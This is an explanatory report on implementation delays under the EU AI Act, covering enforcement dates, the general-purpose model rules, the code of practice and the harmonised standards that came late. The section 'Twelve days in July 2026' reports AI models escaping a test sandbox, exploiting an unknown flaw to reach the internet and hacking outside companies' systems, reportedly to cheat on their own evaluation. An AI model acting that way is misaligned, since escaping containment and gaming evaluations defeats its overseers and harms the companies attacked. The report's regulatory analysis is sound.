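# Implementation delays between AI regulatory decisions and enforceable obligations

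## How the time between adoption and enforcement is measured

An implementation delay is the time between the decision that makes a rule law and the day companies have to obey it, or the day an authority can punish them if they don't. Nearly all regulation has some delay. The European Union's AI Act was the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its earliest rules began to bind companies about seven months after publication, and the EU originally allowed three years for the last ones.

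The delay between adoption and enforcement has mostly practical causes. A firm that sells software for sorting job applications cannot rebuild, test and document it within a week of the rules coming out. The authority that should supervise the firm may have no staff or may not exist yet. Laws also tend to state their requirements in broad terms, so somebody has to write standards or guidance that engineers can work from. Legislatures therefore set later dates for the obligations to take effect, often a different date for each part of a law.

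The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Council (the governments of the member states) and the European Parliament then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The EU's Official Journal published the final text on 12 July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a short list of practices. High-risk systems may be sold if they meet a set of requirements. These include systems for listed sensitive areas, such as hiring or credit scoring (Annex III), and systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products (Annex I). Chatbots and deepfake generators are subject to transparency duties. Most other systems pose little or no risk, according to the European Commission's official overview,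 *AI Act*, and the Act does not regulate them.

These parts did not start together. A single clause holds the dates, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of it, has the wording as first enacted:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date of application | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, AI literacy, prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | 205 |
| General-purpose AI models, governance, penalties (except fines on providers of those models), bodies that certify high-risk systems | 2 August 2025 | 386 |
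| Everything else, including transparency duties, Annex III high-risk systems and market surveillance | 2 August 2026 | 751 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 1,116 |

### From adoption to the first enforcement step

A rule can pass through six stages. The first is adoption, the final decision that makes it law. The second is entry into force, the day the text formally exists as law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, since Article 113 set the date as the twentieth day after publication, but no company had to do anything differently that day. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, entered into force on the third day after publication because the Act's general date of application was by then little more than a week away.

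The date of application, which American statutes call the effective or compliance date, is the day a given duty becomes binding. Different duties in the same law can have different dates, so the table above lists four for the AI Act.

A duty can be binding before anyone can enforce it. The enforceability date is the first day on which an authority can investigate or punish a breach. This requires a legal power to investigate, a penalty set in law, and an existing body to use them, which are not always in place at the same time.

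Some duties also come with a legacy rule, which exempts products already on the market either until a fixed date or until they change significantly. The AI Act has both kinds. AI components of certain large EU-wide IT systems have until 31 December 2030 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A high-risk system for private customers is exempt until its design changes significantly, provided the first unit went on sale before the rules apply. This exemption covers the type and model, so a maker that lawfully put one unit on the market in time can keep selling more, as the preamble to the 2026 regulation explains. A rule can therefore be fully enforceable but not apply to many of the products in use.

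The final milestone is the first enforcement step, when an authority opens an investigation, demands documents or imposes a fine. No statute sets the date of this step, so it can be known only afterwards.

### Turning the stages into numbers

Two subtractions make these stages comparable across countries:

- lag to duty = date of application − date of adoption
- lag to enforceability = enforceability date − date of adoption

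Both are measured in days. Slippage is the part of a lag added after adoption, calculated as the actual date minus the date originally set in the law. In 2026, the EU moved the date for the AI Act's rules on Annex III high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, a slippage of 487 days. A law can have a long lag and no slippage if the legislature planned the whole wait and kept to it.

Researchers who study adaptive policy, or how to make decisions that may need changing later, use the broader term "lead time" for the time an action needs before it works. The lag between adoption and enforcement covers only the legal part of lead time and excludes the time companies then take to change their products.

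Delays can be compared only if each count starts from the same type of event, and EU lawmaking offers several candidates. For the AI Act, European Sources Online lists an informal deal between the negotiators on 9 December 2023, the Parliament's endorsement on 13 March 2024, the Council's on 21 May, signature on 13 June and publication on 12 July. The Act's prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, which was 421 days after the deal, 326 after the Parliament's vote, 234 after signature and 205 after publication. Someone could therefore make the EU look slow or quick by choosing a different starting event.

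Publication is the most sensible starting point for EU acts because Article 113 ties entry into force to it. For US state laws, the nearest equivalent is the governor's signature. The AI Act was published 29 days after it was signed, and the 2026 regulation 16 days after, so EU lags come out a few weeks shorter than they would if counted from signature. This difference hardly matters for lags of several hundred days, but it would for a lag of two months.

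### The prohibited practices, step by step

The AI Act originally banned eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. The EU added a ninth in 2026, aimed mainly at "nudification" apps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

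The lag to duty is 205 days, from 12 July 2024 to 2 February 2025, and the slippage is zero because the EU kept to its date. The bans have no legacy rule. In principle, they cover every AI system, whether a company put it on the market before or after 2 February 2025, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

Even specialists had trouble identifying when the Act became enforceable. Its chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, 386 days after publication, and many lawyers mistook this for the start of enforcement. CMS expected market surveillance and fines from that day, as did Paul, Weiss in its client alert *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was still describing the bans as enforceable since the previous August. The mistake was partly understandable,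 because the Commission's own guidelines had given 2 August 2025 as the date when the rules on governance, enforcement and penalties would apply.

A closer reading of the text gives a later date, as Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (March 2025) argues. The penalties chapter did apply from August 2025, but for AI systems it only obliges member states to write rules on penalties into national law. The power to investigate comes from Article 74, in the chapter on market surveillance. Article 113 gives that chapter no early date, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. Recital 179 in the preamble supports this reading, explaining that the governance and penalties provisions start early so that authorities and national penalty rules would be in place before most of the Act applied.

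The current version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also uses the later date, listing the prohibitions among the rules whose enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The version from before the 2026 amendment also put the start of enforcement in August 2026, so the amendment did not cause the wait. On this reading, the lag to enforceability is 751 days, and none of it is due to slippage. The original text already set enforcement a year later than many lawyers had told their clients.

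For 546 days, companies were subject to a ban that no authority could yet enforce under the AI Act. Paul, Weiss noted that affected people could still seek an injunction in a national court during that time, though the Act gives them no express right to damages. Data protection law also continued to apply, and the Future of Privacy Forum observed that regulators had already used it against some of the same practices.

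Enforcement powers need a body to exercise them, and on 2 August 2026 the necessary bodies were only partly in place. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, enforces the bans for AI systems from the same provider as the underlying model and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. National market surveillance authorities cover everything else and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

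Member states had to name those authorities by 2 August 2025, and most were late. Denmark was the first to adopt a national implementing law, on 8 May 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. In September 2025, Euronews (2025) reported the Irish government's announcement that Ireland had designated some 15 authorities and was among the few states fully ready to enforce. The announcement overstated Ireland's readiness, because the bill to give those authorities their powers over prohibited practices came out only in February 2026. A month later, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) counted only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. On 17 June 2026, less than seven weeks before enforcement was due to begin, a tally by artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the choice of authorities as clear in nine states,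 partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. Austria had not yet appointed a market surveillance authority. The Commission may open a formal infringement procedure against a state that misses the deadline, according to its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

The law as a whole can be treated as enforceable from 2 August 2026, because the AI Office and at least some national authorities could act from then. The date may still differ between countries, and it probably does for a company whose only supervisor would be an Austrian authority. The Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement steps by early 2026, but this isn't evidence that the authorities were reluctant, since their powers to investigate were still months off.

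### Planned, stalled and reversed

The 205 days before the bans applied were a planned transition, which the legislature chose in advance and which was published in the Official Journal. The longer waits in the original calendar, including the extra year before enforcement, were also planned. Planned transitions do not count as slippage, regardless of their length.

Delay can also occur when companies or authorities are waiting for a document that explains or completes a rule. Whether the missing document postpones the obligation depends on how the legislature wrote the law. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) is dated 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are non-binding, so the bans took effect on time without them, but companies had to prepare without knowing how the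 Commission interpreted the law. If a statute instead leaves the content of a duty to a rule that an agency has yet to write, the duty does not bind anyone until the agency finishes the rule.

The remaining cause of delay is reversal, when a court suspends a law or a legislature postpones, rewrites or repeals it before it applies. Reversal is hard to distinguish from delay caused by missing texts. The preamble to the EU's 2026 regulation gives late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. But Article 113 had fixed the date in law, so the Parliament and the Council had to vote to change it.

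## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on the dates the legislature had set, even though the main document explaining how to follow them came out late. Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine them began a year later, so the total lag from decision to enforceability was 751 days.

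| Event | Date | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Legal deadline for the code of practice | 2 May 2025 | 294 |
| Publication of the code | 10 July 2025 | 363 |
| Duties apply to new models | 2 August 2025 | 386 |
| Powers to investigate and fine begin | 2 August 2026 | 751 |
| First formal requests for information | 24 August 2026 | 773 |
| Duties apply to models from before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 1,116 |

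The duties for general-purpose models applied a year before they could be enforced, for two reasons. Article 113 made the chapter on these models apply early but did not do the same for Article 101, which sets the fines. The powers to demand documents, evaluate a model and order corrective measures are in Articles 91 to 93, part of a chapter that took effect later and also contains the market surveillance rules for the bans.

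This time the Commission was clear about the gap. According to Reuters' *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025), a spokesperson confirmed a month before the duties applied that enforcement powers would start only on 2 August 2026. The Commission alone supervises these models, so enforcement did not depend on slow appointments in the member states.

### What providers have to do

The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give it to the authorities on request, and share part of it with companies that build products on the model. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

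Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. The European Commission gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control as examples. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also classify other models this way based on test results, the number of users or access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page.

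Providers in this group must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing such a model. They must then test it, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) also lists a duty to secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The maximum for prohibited practices is 7% of turnover. Under the EU AI Act's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

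Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This exemption applies model by model, so a provider still has to meet every duty for its newer models. It also ends on a fixed date, unlike the exemption for most older high-risk systems. Since providers replace their leading models within months, few people will probably still be using the exempt ones by August 2027.

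### The code of practice

The duties are short and general. For example, the Act requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The legislature left this detail to a code of practice, a voluntary text drawn up under the Act that a provider can follow to show it meets its duties. Article 56 required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties applied.

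The AI Office opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly a thousand participants, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. Independent experts led the work and published a first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025, taking comments after each. The final text came out on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before companies had to comply.

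In early July 2025, before the rules took effect, groups representing Alphabet, Meta, the French model developer Mistral and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML urged the Commission to delay the Act by years, and some politicians supported them, Reuters reported. The Commission kept the start date, and it had little legal choice, because only an amendment to the Act could have changed it.

The EU AI Act's *Article 56* also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the code of practice could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties applied, the Commission confirmed that the code was adequate, so it did not need to write its own rules.

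The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the code does not change a provider's duties, so Meta has the same ones as Google. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission some other way. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The AI Office also promised to work closely with providers during the first year, "in particular those who adhere" to the code, according to the Commission text carried by EUbusiness.

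Signing the code does not give a company a presumption of conformity. If a company follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it complies unless they can show otherwise. The Act grants this presumption only for harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's formal request. The code came out of a different procedure. A signatory could therefore carry out every measure in it and still have to defend itself if the AI Office thought the result fell short of the law.

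A standard would fill this gap, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The Commission instead presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a standard. Companies do use it much like one, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that a standard would. Standards usually take years to write after the Commission requests them, so providers will probably have to manage without the presumption for a long time.

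The code's formal status has weakened. The 2024 wording of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on rgpd.com, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a type of secondary legislation, and give it "general validity" across the Union. The Act didn't define the term, so it's hard to know how much difference this would have made. The 2026 amendment removed this power, and the Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

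### Twelve days in July 2026

In late July 2026, before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

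The AI Office talked to both companies. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public and would send more information (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". Until 2 August, the Act gave it no formal means of doing so. It couldn't compel either company to hand over records of the tests or give access to the models, and it couldn't order new safeguards or fine anyone for what had happened.

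Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His claim conflicts with the officials' account, and the officials were better placed to know what the Commission had heard and when. But his broader concern still applies, because the Commission could not force the companies to tell it more than they had chosen to.

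### The first letters

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, so the date of 29 August given by some outlets cannot be right. They probably used that date because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

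The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital, citing Euractiv, describes two sets of letters. More than 30 firms had to answer questions about copyright, including the summary of their training content. A smaller group of advanced developers received questions about how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

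The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may wrongly suggest that replying was optional. In its rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, the European Union's 2026 regulation uses "simple request" for a letter that a company is free not to answer, as long as any reply is correct. Article 101, which covers models, makes no such distinction and lists failure to comply with a request among the grounds for a fine, so a provider that ignored the letter would risk one.

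In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The start date of the AI Office's powers did not stop it from asking about earlier events.

It is less certain whether the Act covers those events, because it exempts research activities and both companies' models were being tested when they escaped. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the rules apply to a model that escapes from testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. That argument seems plausible for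 a provider with a duty to manage systemic risk, but no court has ruled on it.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In September, Regnier had told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers were in force by then, but four months after they began it had not yet announced a formal investigation of a model provider or a fine.

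### Channels and staff

The AI Office has opened three channels for reporting possible breaches, so it does not have to rely only on what providers tell it. The first is a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. The second, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), is for companies that build a product on someone else's model and believe the model's provider has broken the rules. The third is open to anyone, but it covers AI systems under the AI Office's supervision and not the models themselves. An ordinary user who suspects that a model's provider has skipped its safety tests therefore has no dedicated channel. According to PPC Land, two of the three channels require complainants to give a name.

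The Commission has few staff to follow up on the questions it has just sent to more than 30 companies. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. In June, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different ways of counting. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

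The 2026 regulation requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and the national authorities, but it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement started.

### Was the year without penalties justified?

The Commission defends the year before the AI Office could impose fines as a time for cooperation. Its staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how each company assessed and reduced systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the AI Office's first choice even now that it can impose fines, with formal powers kept for cases where talks aren't enough. The year also gave the AI Office time to build the teams and procedures it needed to use those powers.

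There is some evidence that the talks were useful. Most of the relevant providers signed the code, and Virkkunen said the August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Mätzler found the supervision before August 2026 very cooperative. But these accounts come from the regulator and a representative of the companies it regulates, and both had reasons to like the arrangement. The code's late publication is a stronger argument for the delay. If fines had been available from 2 August 2025, companies could have faced penalties after having only 23 days to read the code that was supposed to guide them.

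Critics can point to the case of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. When the EU asked for access to it in 2026, Anthropic held back, although OpenAI offered access to a new model of its own. Regnier responded, IAPP reported, that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, "once the enforcement powers of the AI Office start in August 2026". Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The approaching deadline may have helped to persuade it. Even so, for those months the EU's access to one of the models that most concerned it depended on Anthropic's consent.

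The case for cooperation is a stronger reason to delay fines than to delay investigative powers. A request for documents is not a punishment, and a cooperating company has little to fear from it. The legislature could have started the investigative powers (Articles 91 and 92) in August 2025 and the fines (Article 101) a year later. Without fines, requests would have been weaker, but a reluctant provider would have had to disobey a legal request rather than refuse a voluntary one. The AI Office could also have asked for records of risk assessments while the models were still new.

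It is unclear how much the AI Office would have done if its powers had started earlier. Its team had about 40 people in mid-2026 and could not have examined many models a year earlier, and some of the dialogues produced the same information anyway. Earlier powers also would not have settled whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. The delay mattered most clearly in the Mythos case, where the AI Office wanted to examine a particular model but had no legal power to require it.

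## The EU's high-risk rules and the standards that came late

Providers of general-purpose models received their code of practice 23 days before their duties began. Providers of high-risk systems would have had less guidance if their duties had begun on schedule. The duties for Annex III systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. By then, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards meant to support those duties, and the Commission had cited none in the Official Journal. The EU had already postponed the duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

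### Why the duties depend on standards

The AI Act describes what a high-risk system must achieve but mostly doesn't specify how to achieve it. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure or a test. A company that sells hiring software can't tell from the Act whether it should measure how often the software rejects a good candidate, how that rate differs between men and women, or both. It also can't tell what error rate is too high.

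Standards should supply this detail. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, explains what each standard needs to contain. An accuracy standard could define how a provider chooses suitable measures and thresholds, tests against them and documents the result, though it could not set a single threshold for every kind of system. A logging standard could list the minimum a system must record, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions. A document containing only recommendations would not be enough, because following it cannot give a company the presumption of conformity.

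Companies don't have to use harmonised standards, so they must still comply when a standard is missing. But they lose the easiest way of showing compliance. They have to make their own case that a system is accurate or robust enough, and an authority may disagree.

For some products, a missing standard also changes who checks the system. Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, a provider of an Annex III biometric system can assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If there are none, and no official substitute, it must hire an outside certification body. According to the newsletter adamleonsmith, the EU's Radio Equipment Directive had a similar problem, and nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessment of certain cybersecurity duties until standards arrived in 2025.

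### From request to Official Journal

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text.

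EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to complete the whole procedure for the AI Act:

| Step | What happens | Usual length | Time for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards and the standards bodies accept or refuse | One month to reply | 892 days, including drafting |
| Drafting | JTC 21's working groups write a text and agree on it | No fixed length | Included above |
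| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | 12 weeks | 84 days |
| Comment resolution | The working group answers the comments and revises the text | No fixed length | 140 days, including the vote |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies approve or reject the final text | 8 weeks | Included above |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | A few weeks | 125 days, including Commission review |
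| Review and citation | The Commission checks the standard against the law and cites it in the Official Journal | No fixed length | Included above |

The process took 1,241 days, or about three years and five months, from the Commission's request on 22 May 2023 to the citation, which the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026. The draft entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, and the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. The stage record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows formal approval on 11 June 2026.

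CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July, and the citation followed in October. Some accounts, including the European Parliamentary Research Service's, date both to October. The distinction between publication and citation matters to companies because only a cited standard can give the presumption of conformity.

Even after the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

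### Two missed deadlines

The Commission's request of May 2023 set a deadline of April 2025. The Commission wanted an early start, so it sent the request 417 days before the AI Act was published in the Official Journal. The experts therefore began work from a proposal that the Parliament and the Council were still changing.

By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays to the Commission, and some of the work had barely begun. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce for JTC 21, reported that month that the committee had adopted the project for a quality management standard. By then, about 16 months had passed since the request, and only seven remained until the deadline. The April 2025 edition of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warned readers to expect delays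 and predicted that drafts would enter public consultation over the summer, but none did until the end of October.

The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025, after the original deadline had passed. Article 1 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets the new deadline at 31 August 2025. The Parliament's research service also gives August 2025, but the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides on JTC 21's work, incorrectly gives August 2026.

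The new deadline was only 69 days away when the Commission adopted it, and no draft had reached public enquiry. In February 2024 the Commission had announced that it planned to revise the request, so officials may have chosen the date when it still looked achievable. By September 2025 the committee was projecting its first standards for the second half of 2026, and this proved correct for one of them.

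### Why the drafting took so long

Almost three quarters of the time for EN 18286 had passed before the public enquiry began, so the main causes of the delay must lie in the drafting. One was the amount of work. The Commission asked for standards on ten topics, from risk management to conformity assessment, and they have to fit together. For instance, EN 18286, the quality management standard, has to connect with the risk management standard, which was still a working draft when the enquiry opened. JTC 21 also had projects that the Commission had not requested. A sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 standards in development in 2026. In September 2025, the CEN and CENELEC technical boards stopped registering projects unrelated to the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the comments on the requested standards.

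The subject was also new. Standards committees often save time by adopting international standards, but the JRC found that the existing ones for AI mostly deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage the risk that its credit-scoring software loses money and still treat applicants unfairly. The aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, also did not match the Act's, so the European Commission requested a new standard. In 2024, JTC 21 also declined to develop its risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with the international bodies.

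JTC 21 had to negotiate new standards among its participants, who come from more than 20 countries and include large and small companies, researchers, consumer organisations and campaign groups. According to the Council slides, many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The JRC reported that members had often struggled to agree even on which projects to start and what each should cover.

Legal vetting is harder to assess. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the European Commission to monitor their development closely. In reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission listed its changes since then, including new guidance for the officials who check standards. For AI, it reviewed the standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials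 went through every draft.

The Commission argues that early checks prevent rejections at the end. Its relatively quick citation of EN 18286 supports this, but early checks can also cause more rewriting during drafting. The dates alone can't show whether the checks saved time overall. The checks probably weren't the main cause of the delay, since the committee was already well behind by September 2024, months before the full review.

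Late standards are also common outside AI. The revision of Europe's main cement standard has taken more than a decade, according to adamleonsmith. The EU could have anticipated some of the delay when it set the dates for the high-risk rules.

### Speed against consensus

In mid-October 2025, the CEN and CENELEC technical boards adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC could also publish a draft without a formal vote if it won enough support at public enquiry, leaving the comments for the next version.

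Some experts in the working groups objected, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan to address their concerns. Sensible comments at enquiry can normally improve the text before anyone relies on it, but under the shortcut the Commission could cite a standard before its known problems are fixed in a revision. Slides by CEN-CENELEC (2026) on the role of small-business and societal organisations show that these groups can comment during both the enquiry and the formal vote, so skipping the vote removes one of their chances to comment.

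CEN-CENELEC answered that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft, that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measures were temporary. The Commission was pressing for delivery, and at a session on the standards it called them "long-overdue", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

The small drafting group is easier to justify than skipping the vote. For EN 18286, comment resolution and the vote took 140 days, compared with 892 days for everything before the enquiry. Dropping them would save a few months at most and leave the text less carefully corrected. A small drafting group can shorten the much longer stage before the enquiry, and outsiders can still see and challenge its work.

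EN 18286 appears to have gone through a vote, since its stage record shows that one closed. It also had broad support. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC, a European consumer organisation, contributed from the start. But the standard may have been the easiest of the set to agree on, because it deals with how a company organises its work and leaves the harder technical questions to other standards.

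Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, also complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the standards work and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing a list of affiliations need not delay the drafting much, and it would help outsiders judge whether a small drafting group is balanced.

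### What is still in draft

As of October 2026, EN 18286 was the only requested standard that had been finished. It supports Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system covering areas such as design, testing, data and the reporting of serious incidents. A company can use EN 18286 to organise its compliance work, but it still has no cited standard for deciding whether its system is accurate enough or its training data good enough. CEN-CENELEC therefore overstated the standard's effect when it wrote that it "changes everything".

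The drafts on risk management and cybersecurity are the furthest along of the main standards still to come. The enquiry draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the cybersecurity draft was submitted to enquiry on 7 May, 253 days late. The standards on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness form a two-part "trustworthiness framework", whose scope JTC 21 was still redefining in autumn 2025. At that time, working drafts on datasets and bias were tentatively due in December.

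The target of having the key standards by the end of 2026 therefore cannot be met. Germany's public consultation on the risk management draft, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November. EN 18286 was cited 265 days after its enquiry closed. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in early August 2027, about four months before the Annex III duties apply. Skipping the vote could bring this forward, while difficult comments could delay it until after the duties apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need another extension.

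Four months is a short time to redesign a product. Companies can start earlier by working from the drafts, at the risk that the final text will differ. In 2026, JTC 21 was still developing a technical report to help companies prepare, with an overview of the coming standards and the kinds of requirements they are likely to contain.

### The fallback the Commission did not use

The AI Act includes a fallback in case standards do not arrive. Article 41 of the 2024 text allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which are technical rules in an implementing act. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from a harmonised standard. The Commission can use this power if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if it also has no reason to expect a cited standard within a reasonable time.

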